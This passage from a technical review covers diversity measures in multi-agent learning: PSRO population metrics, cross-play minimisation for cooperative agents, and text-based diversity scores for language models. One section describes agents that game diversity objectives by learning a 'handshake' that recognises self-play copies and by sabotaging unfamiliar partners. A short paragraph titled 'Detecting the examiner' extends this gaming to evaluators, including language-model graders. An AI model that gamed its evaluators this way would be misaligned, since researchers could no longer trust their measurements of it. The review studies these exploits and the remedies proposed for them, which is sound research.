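where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the two players' equilibrium mixtures and $\lfloor M \rfloor_+$ replaces every negative payoff with zero. If both players share one population in a symmetric game, wins and losses balance at equilibrium, so the score is half the average size of the payoffs, ignoring their signs. It is large only if these agents win and lose by wide margins.

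Expected cardinality is related to the determinant of a similarity matrix, but measures similarity by payoffs:

$$\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(I - (MM^{\top} + I)^{-1}\bigr) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i} ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^{\top}$. Each independent direction among the payoff vectors contributes between 0 and 1, and contributes more if the vectors extend further along it.

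Convex-hull enlargement comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*. It is the distance from a new agent's payoff vector $m$ to the nearest mixture of the existing ones:

$$\min_{\beta \ge 0,\; \sum_j \beta_j = 1} \lVert M^{\top}\beta - m \rVert .$$

Suppose both players choose from a population of rock and paper. Adding scissors raises the population's effective diversity from 0 to 0.33 and its expected cardinality from 1 to 1.5. A third measure is the distance from the new strategy's payoff vector to the nearest mixture of the existing ones. Scissors has the payoff vector (−1, 1) against rock and paper, which gives a distance of 2.12, while a second copy of rock would give a distance of zero. All three measures therefore reward a wider spread of payoff vectors. The set of all mixtures of these vectors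 is the population's gamescape.

### Why a larger gamescape may not help

Yao and colleagues object that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for making a population harder to exploit. They judge a population $\Pi$ by its population exploitability, the exploitability of the best mixture $\sigma$ that it allows:

$$\mathcal{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma} \mathcal{E}(\sigma) .$$

Judging a population by its best mixture is fairer than judging it by the one PSRO currently uses. Liu and colleagues give the example of a player who has rock, paper and scissors and faces an opponent with only rock. PSRO then has the player choose paper every time, which is easy to exploit, even though the player could play perfectly by mixing all three equally.

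The counterexample that Yao and colleagues use in their proof extends rock-paper-scissors. The first player also has a strong version of each move, which beats the ordinary version of the same move. The payoffs to the first player are:

| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
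| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The first player's population consists of scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The opponent's consists of rock, paper and an agent that plays rock half the time and paper the other half. The first player can add either strong scissors or an agent that plays rock half the time and strong rock the other half.

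| Addition | Payoff vector | Distance outside the gamescape | Guaranteed payoff | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1/5 | 0.40 |
| Strong scissors | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Half rock, half strong rock | (1/2, −1, −1/4) | 0.43 | 1/5 | 0.40 |

The guaranteed payoff $v$ is the least that the population's best mixture can earn against any opponent. Before strong scissors is added, this mixture is two parts scissors, two parts strong rock and one part strong paper, and it earns 1/5 against any move. After it is added, the first player can play the three strong moves equally often and earn 1/3. The opponent's current population always loses 1 to strong paper, so the population exploitability is $(1 - v)/2$.

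Strong scissors has the same payoff vector as ordinary scissors because no agent in the opponent's population plays scissors. It therefore adds nothing to the gamescape, but it makes the population harder to exploit. The other agent is useless because it never does better than strong rock, which the population already has. It enlarges the gamescape only because it does worse than strong rock against rock.

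Convex-hull enlargement is greater with the useless agent, but effective diversity is 1 with either addition. Expected cardinality is even slightly higher with strong scissors (1.61 against 1.59), because it also depends on the length of the payoff vectors. The example therefore doesn't show that the three measures are equally misleading.

An agent can also get an unusual payoff vector by losing to opponents that the rest of the population beats. The method of Liu and colleagues can train an agent to do this, because it calculates whether winning or losing against a given opponent would take the new agent further outside the gamescape and trains the agent towards that result. They warn that after a bad start this pushes the agent towards worse rewards, so they train it in the ordinary way first.

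### The policy hull

The alternative that Yao and colleagues propose is to compare a new agent with mixtures of policies instead of mixtures of payoffs. The policy hull $\mathcal{H}$ of a population is the set of all policies one can get by choosing among its agents at random, with any probabilities. Their method, PSD-PSRO, trains each new agent to maximise

$$u(\pi, \sigma_{-i}) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{dist}(\pi, \pi') ,$$

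where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the opponent's mixture and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. The distance is the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions, over the situations the new agent meets. A copy of an existing agent gets no diversity reward, and neither does a mixture of existing agents.

If one population's policy hull contains another's, its population exploitability is no higher, because it can use every mixture the other can. The same is not guaranteed for gamescapes, since two different policies can have the same payoff vector. Yao and colleagues also prove that an exact solution of their objective always enlarges the hull until it contains an equilibrium, so if the method can no longer enlarge the hull, it has found one.

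The guarantee is limited because a larger hull isn't necessarily harder to exploit. In the counterexample, adding ordinary rock would enlarge the policy hull but leave the population exploitability at 0.40, since strong rock is never worse. Ordinary rock and strong scissors are both 1.15 from the hull by straight-line distance between the probabilities of the six moves, and both are infinitely far from it by KL divergence. Only the payoff term in the objective could distinguish strong scissors, which is useful, from ordinary rock, which isn't, and that term is calculated only against the opponent's current mixture. In practice, the method also trains approximate best responses and checks only a sample of policies from the hull.

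The experiments were still encouraging. On a payoff table of 888 agents for the video game StarCraft II, PSD-PSRO reached lower exploitability than the other variants, including those that use expected cardinality and convex-hull enlargement. In Goofspiel, a game in which players secretly bid cards for prizes, its final agents won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO and 64% against the variant based on effective diversity. The Goofspiel and poker experiments did not include expected cardinality or convex-hull enlargement, so the evidence against them comes from simpler games.

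The weight on diversity strongly affected exploitability in Leduc poker, which has only six cards. Exploitability was 0.590 with no diversity reward, 0.356 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.664 with a weight of 5, so too much weight on diversity was worse than none.

### Using exploitability to choose new agents

Zhang and colleagues tested PSD-PSRO in a larger version of Goofspiel, with 13 cards. They tried four rules for mixing the opponents in step 2, and estimated the population exploitability after about 154 million steps of play:

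| Rule for mixing opponents | Ordinary PSRO | PSD-PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The diversity reward clearly helped with the last two rules, but the differences with the first two were small compared with the variation between runs. At the first checkpoint, after 19 million steps, PSD-PSRO was behind with all four rules, so the reward slowed progress early on.

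Their own method, Global PSRO, trains several candidates against different mixtures of opponents. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, and adds the one with the lowest estimate. On the same game it reached 0.046, while the best of the 13 other versions reached 0.132. Choosing at random from the same candidates gave much worse results, so most of the benefit seems to come from the selection.

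Rewarding candidates for being different also improved Global PSRO, although the gains outside Leduc poker were small or inconsistent. Diversity therefore seems more useful for proposing new agents than for deciding which to keep. The method requires extra training to estimate exploitability and applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

The same need for varied opponents arises when a language model writes the agents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the model writes each new policy as a program, using a prompt that contains existing opponents. If the prompt includes only opponents with enough weight in the equilibrium, it may contain just one. Including the top five adds variety, which encourages more general policies.

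### What payoffs add to actions

Liu and colleagues argue that comparing agents only by their actions ignores what those actions achieve. In a maze, for example, a slightly different policy can lead to a very different reward. They therefore reward both behavioural diversity, based on the situations and actions that occur in play, and response diversity, based on payoffs.

They tested each part in a game whose players choose points on a plane with several humps, some of which beat one another in a cycle. The final exploitability, multiplied by 100, was 13.2 without a diversity reward, 13.8 with response diversity, 41.1 with behavioural diversity and 13.3 with both. By this score, neither kind of diversity helped.

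Liu and colleagues prefer to score a population by the payoff its best mixture can guarantee, which they call population effectivity. On this measure, using both rewards gave the best result against the strongest opponents they tested, but the difference was small (−0.122, compared with −0.125 when using neither). In a full simulated football match, agents trained with both rewards had the largest goal difference against the game's built-in teams. They also won 60% of games on average against agents trained with the other methods.

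The poor result for behavioural diversity seems to conflict with the success of the policy hull, which Yao and colleagues tested in a similar game. In their test, exploitability multiplied by 100 fell from 40.9 without the diversity reward to 1.7 with the reward at its best weight. The results may differ because the behavioural reward of Liu and colleagues compares the new agent only with the current equilibrium mixture. An agent could therefore earn that reward by copying an older member of the population that the equilibrium no longer uses. The policy hull contains every member, so an agent gets no reward for copying any of them.

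### Test partners that call for different responses

In cooperative games, low payoffs with a partner may only mean that the partner is weak. For testing a cooperative agent, it matters more whether different partners require it to do different things. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore choose test partners by the diversity of the best responses to them. They test zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with partners the agent has never met. Their main test environment is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and make soup.

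Suppose that one partner fetches onions from the left of the kitchen and another from the right. If the best response to both is to wait by the pot and serve the soup, the second partner adds little to the test. Choosing partners by their own behaviour could still select both. The alternative works as follows:

1. Give one cook the normal reward plus random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up an onion. The other cook gets only the normal reward and learns to respond to the first.
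2. Count how often each event occurs in the responding cook's play. The counts form a vector $\theta_i$.
3. Calculate the similarity $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ between every two best responses.
4. Sample many subsets of partners and keep the one whose similarity matrix has the largest determinant.
5. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

Wang and colleagues compared choosing partners by the best responses to them with choosing partners by their own event counts. They used each method to select subsets of 2 to 15 partners from 176 candidates in one kitchen. Choosing by best response gave more diverse best responses. This is expected, since the method selects for that score, but it confirms that varied partners don't automatically call for varied responses. It is more surprising that the partners themselves also looked more varied in plots of their behaviour, for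 example by making more use of the counters.

The counts are still measures designed by hand. The method treats two best responses as identical if they involve the same events in a different order. Wang and colleagues accept that designing the events takes a thorough understanding of the task and that no list is likely to be complete.

They also checked whether the chosen partners rank methods as people do. They had 145 people play with agents from several training methods in two kitchens, and compared the resulting ranking of five methods with those from three sets of artificial partners. A correlation of 1 means the same order:

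| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by best response | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, so the result in the first kitchen is weak evidence. The second kitchen gives better evidence that the whole procedure works. But the experiment didn't include a set of partners chosen by behaviour, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from comparing best responses.

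The same idea can guide the training of partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes BRDiv, which trains each partner to do well with its own best response and badly with the other partners' best responses. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to train with partners that merely behave differently. *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports worse coordination with new partners in Overcooked when the training population was the most behaviourally diverse. *PopGen* (2026) reports that rewards with new partners rose with diversity, but the gains levelled off beyond a population of four.

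### When best responses are unreliable

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library with test partners for three cooperative games, points out that two partners may behave almost identically even though the best response to each fails with the other. This can happen if the responses are brittle, so that a tiny change in the partner's behaviour disrupts them. The library's developers therefore checked the partners' behaviour as well as their cross-play scores. They trained a network to identify each pair from a record of its play, and found that the records of different pairs mostly formed separate clusters. This shows that the pairs behave in recognisably different ways, but a network can also recognise a pair by a habit that doesn't affect cooperation.

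In large games, researchers can't calculate exact best responses, so they train approximate ones. In *JaxAHT*, agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher with a test partner than the policy trained as that partner's best response. Two partners may therefore appear to call for different responses only because training failed to find one policy that works well with both.

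## How do cooperative agents exploit a diversity objective?

Two partners can look incompatible by accident if they haven't been trained well enough. Agents can also learn to be incompatible deliberately when the training objective rewards it, by playing badly with anyone they don't recognise. They then count as different without having learned a different way to play.

### Why low cross-play suggests a different convention

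A convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as which side of a corridor to keep to. A low cross-play score suggests that two agents follow different conventions, while differences that don't matter to a partner leave the score high. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two Overcooked teams that take different routes around the kitchen but can swap cooks and still serve as many soups.

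Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar. Their method, LIPO, therefore trains each agent $\pi$ in a population $D$ to maximise

$$J(\pi,\pi) - \lambda \max_{\pi' \in D,\; \pi' \neq \pi} J(\pi,\pi') ,$$

where $J(\pi,\pi')$ is the average return when $\pi$ plays with $\pi'$. The first term is the agent's self-play score. The second is its cross-play score with the most compatible other agent, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Researchers call this approach cross-play minimisation. The version of BRDiv in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* subtracts a sum over all the other agents' best responses instead of the maximum.

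Sarkar and colleagues derive almost the same objective from a practical goal. Suppose that for each new partner, one can pick whichever agent in the population suits that partner best. Adding $\pi$ then raises the expected score by at least

$$p(\pi)\Bigl[J(\pi,\pi) - \max_{\pi' \in D} J(\pi,\pi')\Bigr] ,$$

where $D$ is the population before the addition and $p(\pi)$ is the probability that a new partner plays like $\pi$. The bracket is the LIPO objective with $\lambda = 1$. The objective leaves out $p(\pi)$, so it can give a high score to an agent that plays like no partner anyone will ever meet.

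Cross-play minimisation works well when agents cannot recognise each other. In a game called Blind Bandits, two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. They score if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, which random players do a quarter of the time. One exact sequence of choices scores more, but random players find it only once in 64 games. Over ten runs, rewarding different actions almost always led both agents to the common solution, which many different sequences satisfy. Cross-play minimisation consistently led the second agent to the rare, higher-scoring sequence. If the second agent had learned another version of the common solution, it would also have scored when paired with the first agent, and that cross-play score would have cancelled its self-play score.

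An agent with high cross-play can still add diversity, though. *ConventionPlay* (2026) notes that an adaptive agent can follow several conventions depending on its partner. A robot that waits to see which side the other robot takes is compatible with everyone, so the objective treats it as a copy. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) also objects that it is unclear whether maximising this kind of diversity makes agents more robust.

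### A handshake in two moves

The exploit works because self-play and cross-play soon lead to different situations, which the agent can learn to tell apart:

1. The agent makes an early move that costs little and that only a copy of itself will answer in the right way. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake.
2. If the partner answers correctly, the agent plays normally, which keeps its self-play score high.
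3. If not, the agent does whatever lowers the shared score most.

In an Overcooked example, one cook puts a plate in a strange place. A copy of that cook picks it up, but any other partner carries on fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook sabotages the game. Self-play alone doesn't prevent this, because the copy always moves the plate, so the sabotage is never triggered and never lowers the self-play score.

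An invented game shows why the objective can prefer a handshake to a new convention. Two robots meet in a corridor. In the first move, each can flash a light. In the second, each keeps left, keeps right or parks across the corridor. The light has no effect on the score, which both robots share:

| | Left | Right | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Park** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

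The population already contains a robot that never flashes and always keeps left. With $\lambda = 0.5$, three possible additions score as follows:

| New robot | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeps right | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flashes, then keeps left if the partner flashed and parks if not | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |

The objective ranks the third robot highest, although it keeps left like the existing robot. It beats the robot that keeps right because parking scores lower than a mismatch between conventions. If parking scored 0, the two would tie, even though only the robot that keeps right has a different convention. Few real partners would block a corridor because someone failed to flash a light, so $p(\pi)$ for the third robot is close to zero.

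Charakorn and colleagues themselves warn that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against partners who behave differently, which could make the agents unsuitable for playing with people. LIPO can still find real alternatives. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, eight agents from one run had six different preferences for what to cook.

### Sabotage in Hanabi

Sabotage is easier to count in Hanabi, where players lay cards in order without seeing their own hands. Three wrongly played cards end the game with a score of zero. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four existing ones. Their baseline was a simpler version of LIPO, in which the new agent played a quarter of its games with the existing agent and had its rewards reversed in those games.

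The baseline agents averaged about 23.9 out of 25 in self-play and at most 0.01 with the agent they had trained against, so they satisfied the objective almost perfectly. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that it could tell, from the information revealed so far, was unplayable. The baseline agents did this between 1.14 and 2.36 times a game, depending on which agent they had trained against. They also did it 1.57 times a game with the other three existing agents, which they had never met, so they had apparently learned to recognise when they were playing with themselves and to sabotage any other partner.

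The remedy, ADVERSITY, relies on the fact that players can't see all the cards. Many different deals and histories are consistent with what a player has seen. At each step, the method picks one of two interpretations at random:

- The existing agent made all the earlier moves and will make the next one. The reward is reversed.
- An earlier version of the new agent made the earlier moves, and the new agent will make the next one. The reward is normal.

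The player sees the same thing in both cases, so it can't tell from the history whether to cooperate. It can only choose moves that agents of its own kind will interpret correctly and the existing agent will misinterpret. Agents trained this way made the suspicious plays at most 0.10 times per game, about the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets.

Scores with other partners also show the difference. These are the results for agents trained to be incompatible with Rank Bot, which prefers hints about a card's number:

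| Partner | Baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.18 |
| Color Bot, which prefers hints about colour | 1.07 | 19.76 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates people | 0.81 | 9.76 |
| Agent trained with off-belief learning | 0.43 | 20.39 |

The ADVERSITY agent uses colour hints to indicate playable cards, which would explain why it does badly with Rank Bot but well with Color Bot. The baseline agent fails with all four bots.

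ADVERSITY needs a simulator and a game in which players take turns and see each other's moves. It also takes a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to train many agents. Above all, it needs hidden information. In the standard version of Overcooked, there is nothing to reinterpret because both cooks see the whole kitchen, and no alternative history can hide the fact that a plate hasn't moved.

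### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, hides the partner's identity in games where everything is visible. It adds a third kind of training, called mixed-play. At each step in the first part of a game, each player's move comes at random from either the new agent or the most compatible existing one. At a random moment, and without notice, the new agent takes over both players, and only the rest of the game counts for training. The objective becomes

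$$J(\pi,\pi) - \alpha J(\pi,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi,\pi^*) ,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible existing agent and $J_M$ is the average return after the switch. A failed handshake no longer tells the agent that its reward is reversed, because the game may have switched to self-play.

In the corridor game, mixed-play makes each robot flash half the time. Two handshake robots then pass each other only if both flashed, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise they score −1, so their average is −0.5. Robots that keep right still score 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the real alternative, keeping right, has a higher total (2.0) than the handshake (1.0).

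Sarkar and colleagues tested the method on a line with five positions. Two players move at the same time for two turns and score by landing on the same spot, up to a total of 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. They trained a second agent to differ from the first, with four weights on mixed-play:

| Weight $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
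|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

If cross-play were the only measure, the agent that stepped off the line would count as the most diverse. A weight of 0.5 worked best, while a weight of 1 made the second agent too similar to the first. Sarkar and colleagues could see this because they knew what sabotage looked like in this game and had written test partners by hand.

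They also trained two agents to play Overcooked with people, one using a population of partners made with mixed-play and the other using a population made without it. In tests with 25 people, in a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the first agent averaged 3.68 and the second averaged 2.48. It's hard to say how much of the difference came from preventing sabotage, because the partners trained with mixed-play were also better at the game. The weakest of them scored 4.92 in self-play, while the best partner trained without mixed-play scored 4.56.

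Mixed-play relies on the assumption that repeating a handshake after the switch lowers the return. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when agents can signal without lowering their return. Suppose the robots can flash ten times before they move, and the handshake robot checks only the last flash. If the switch is equally likely to come after any of the ten, it disturbs the handshake only one time in ten. The handshake's average return in mixed-play is then 0.85, and its total is 2.35, compared with 2.0 for keeping right, so the objective again favours the handshake.

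### Restarting from simulated states

CoMeDi practises self-play from only one point in each mixed game. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) uses a model of the environment to start simulated self-play from any situation from cross-play. This method, XPM-Sim, therefore gives an agent many more unfamiliar situations in which it must cooperate, and it needs no separate mixed-play games.

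They tested it on a task in which two moving points have to meet at one of four landmarks. Leaving the area ends the game early, so an agent can easily sabotage it. Each method trained eight agents:

| Method | Cross-play games ended early | Average self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 59% | 2.12 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.67 |
| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 21.50 |

The percentages are averages over the eight agents. With CoMeDi, only the last two agents ended games early, in 17.5% and 57% of their games. Four landmarks allow only four obvious conventions, so sabotage may have appeared because few other distinct behaviours remained. XPM-Sim nearly eliminated early endings, but its agents performed worse at the task than CoMeDi's. Counting early endings also misses sabotage inside the boundary, such as moving away from the partner.

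XPM-Sim requires information about how the environment responds to each action. When this is unavailable, Loo and colleagues train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the response. They used this version in Overcooked, where training a large population took far fewer steps in the real environment. In the smallest kitchen, Cramped Room, the XPM-Sim agents served an average of 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. CoMeDi's agents served 1.58 in cross-play and LIPO's served 2.40. Loo and colleagues interpret the wide gap between self-play and cross-play as diversity, but they did not count sabotage in Overcooked, where it is harder to define.

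### Rewarding only rational play

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that sabotage can produce such gaps in the same kitchen. Their CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play but 2 in cross-play, where they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

They argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the problem in general, because sabotage doesn't always require recognising anyone. Their example is a game with a single move, in which both players receive the same payoff:

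| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two natural conventions are A with C and B with E. Both pairs score 1, and swapping partners gives 0. If the first pair switches from C to D, its self-play score falls by only 0.1, but D paired with B scores −1. The objective subtracts cross-play scores, so with both cross-play pairings counted at a weight of 0.25, it rises from 2 to 2.15, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. The game has no earlier move that could serve as a handshake, so there is nothing for mixed-play to disguise.

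Lauffer and colleagues instead require each agent to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. D fails this test. To enforce the requirement, their algorithm trains each agent with its own partner, called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator, so it is never rewarded for a low score. The manipulator receives the diversity objective and plays so that the agent learns a policy incompatible with the rest of the population. The manipulators are not needed after training.

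The clearest evidence comes from a game in which two players collect red or green coins and score when their colours match. Lauffer and colleagues added a square whose only purpose is to penalise both players by 0.1 for every step that either stands on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to use this square in cross-play, while agents trained with the new method avoided it. In the original game, the agents trained with the new method first collected different colours, then changed colour in response to the mismatch to get part of the reward.

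In Cramped Room, the new method's agents scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little genuine diversity. This seems too strong, because they found incompatible behaviour there in another experiment, where they trained a rational partner to expose weaknesses in a fixed agent that scored 240 in self-play. The partner moved counterclockwise around the kitchen while the agent expected clockwise movement, and the pair scored only 4.6. The new method also trains the agents with one another a little, using the normal reward, so their high cross-play score may partly mean that they learned to adapt.

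The definition of rationality also has a gap, because it counts the handshake robot in the corridor game as rational. The robot is a best response to a partner that always flashes and keeps left, since it never has a reason to park with that partner. The training procedure guards against this better than the definition does, because parking never increases the robot's reward with any partner, so nothing in training encourages it. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the procedure always produces rational agents. It also takes about three times as long as ordinary cross-play minimisation and needs large batches of games to stay stable.

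### Detecting the examiner

In cross-play, a cooperative agent can satisfy a diversity measure by recognising unfamiliar partners and sabotaging the game with them. Similar exploits are possible whenever a measure depends on how an agent responds to its evaluator, which may be a language model that grades text. Agents in competitive games can also look unusual by losing on purpose. Foot contact is harder to exploit this way, because a runner has to change its gait to change the measure. A useful check for cooperative agents is to test them with additional partners that played no part in training, as in Hanabi. An agent with a real alternative convention should do well with some of these partners, whereas one that sabotages every unfamiliar partner will fail with all of them.

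## Do text-based scores detect different strategies or only different wording?

An agent built on a language model acts mainly by writing, so researchers usually compare such agents by comparing their texts. Answers can differ in form, such as vocabulary, notation and layout (surface-level diversity), or in the strategy behind them (approach-level diversity). Someone who asks a model for five solutions to a problem probably wants five different strategies, but most scores also depend on wording, and some depend only on wording.

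### Words, embeddings and judges

The cheapest scores count shared words. An $n$-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the bigram distance between two texts is the share of their word pairs that they don't have in common:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|G(A) \cap G(B)|}{|G(A) \cup G(B)|} ,$$

where $G(A)$ is the set of word pairs in text $A$. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines two other common scores. Distinct-$n$ is the number of different $n$-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. It tends to fall as answers get longer and phrases recur, so there is also a version that adjusts for length. Self-BLEU measures how much each answer overlaps with all the others and averages the results, so lower values mean more diversity.

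An invented example shows how these scores can go wrong. The task is to find the least value of $x^2 - 6x + 11$, which equals $(x-3)^2 + 2$. There are three short solutions:

- **A:** the least value is 2 because squares are never negative
- **B:** a square cannot fall below zero so the minimum is 2
- **C:** the least value is 2 because the slope is zero there

A and B make the same argument in different words, while C uses calculus.

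| Pair | Approach | Word pairs in common | Bigram distance | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | 1 of 18 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A and C | different | 5 of 14 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Both scores rate A and B as the more diverse pair.

Embeddings are meant to get closer to a text's meaning. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. The most common embedding-based diversity score is the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) over all pairs of texts. The determinant and the Vendi score can also use embeddings, but then they can only be as good as those embeddings.

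The most direct method is to decide which answers are equivalent and count the groups. A language model can sort the answers to one prompt into clusters. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied language models' answers are, uses a smaller network trained for the purpose. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the benchmark's developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by what the second answer would offer a user who had already seen the first. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores. One is the number of different groups among $k$ answers. The other adds up the quality of the answers that start a new group, with less weight on later ones, so repeating a good answer does not raise the score.

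### Lee and colleagues' paraphrase test

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested all these kinds of score on mathematics. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they differed in mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, for example), problem setup or viewpoint.

The researchers chose 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, and 17 people with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field judged whether each pair used the same approach. Each pair got two independent labels, which matched for 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so even people often find it hard to say what counts as a different approach.

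Lee and colleagues then rewrote the solutions without changing the approach. The lighter rewrites changed only local wording or notation, such as writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$. After these rewrites, pairs with the same approach were further apart than pairs with different approaches, by both bigram and cosine distance. Changing the whole presentation as well, for example from verbose to compact, made little further difference.

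Text-based scores can also miss differences in strategy, because solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach. They restate the same conditions, define the same variables and present the answer in the same way. In the median problem, a word in a solution appeared, on average, in 61% of all the correct solutions. Both distances were much worse at telling approaches apart when this overlap was high.

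An older experiment by Tevet and Berant (2021) supports the same conclusion. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that cosine distance was the best automatic measure of variety in content in that experiment, though people did better. But every score based on a neural network did worse on texts chosen so that variety in form did not predict variety in content.

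### Telling two approaches from three

To test the scores on more solutions than people could label, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. It disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs that both people labelled the same way, so the other 10 disagreements must be among the 16 pairs the two people labelled differently. The judge is therefore reliable for clear cases but not for borderline ones.

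They kept 469 problems that have at least three approaches a small model can carry out. For each problem, they took two sets of four correct solutions, with one set covering one more approach than the other, and checked whether each score ranked the set with more approaches higher. Besides the bigram distance, self-BLEU and cosine distance, they tested two scores designed for mathematics. One is the share of equations in a set that are distinct. The other, RPD, uses a language model to break each solution into steps and compares the embeddings of the steps.

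All the scores did well at telling one approach from two. They did much worse at telling two from three or three from four, which is what matters for judging whether an already varied set has become more varied. RPD had no clear advantage over counting word pairs, although it needs a language model. The results were similar with other embedding models and with harder problems from mathematical olympiads.

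The drop may be partly due to the judge. If it counts three approaches in a set, there may be only two, one of which it has split. Such borderline decisions matter more when the sets differ by one approach out of three or four. But Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and the paraphrase test does not depend on a judge.

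### Training that preserves the score but loses approaches

Rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning makes language models better at mathematics but often makes their answers less varied. Several methods therefore add a reward for diversity. Lee and colleagues compared three of them with GRPO, a standard method that here rewards only correctness. DQO rewards sets of solutions whose embeddings differ from one another, as measured by the determinant of their similarity matrix. DIVER-TD rewards solutions that share few words with the others, and DIVER-ED rewards solutions with equations that don't appear in the others.

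The measure of success was coverage of approaches, the number of approaches one would expect to find among $N$ correct solutions. If a model produces $M$ correct solutions and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{cov}@N = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right) .$$

For example, suppose 63 of 64 solutions use one approach and the last uses another. A random sample of 16 includes the rare approach a quarter of the time, so the coverage is 1.25. The table gives the average coverage over 150 problems with $N = 16$, along with accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems. The two models are versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

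| Training | Accuracy, 3B | Coverage, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Coverage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| DIVER-TD | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| DIVER-ED | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

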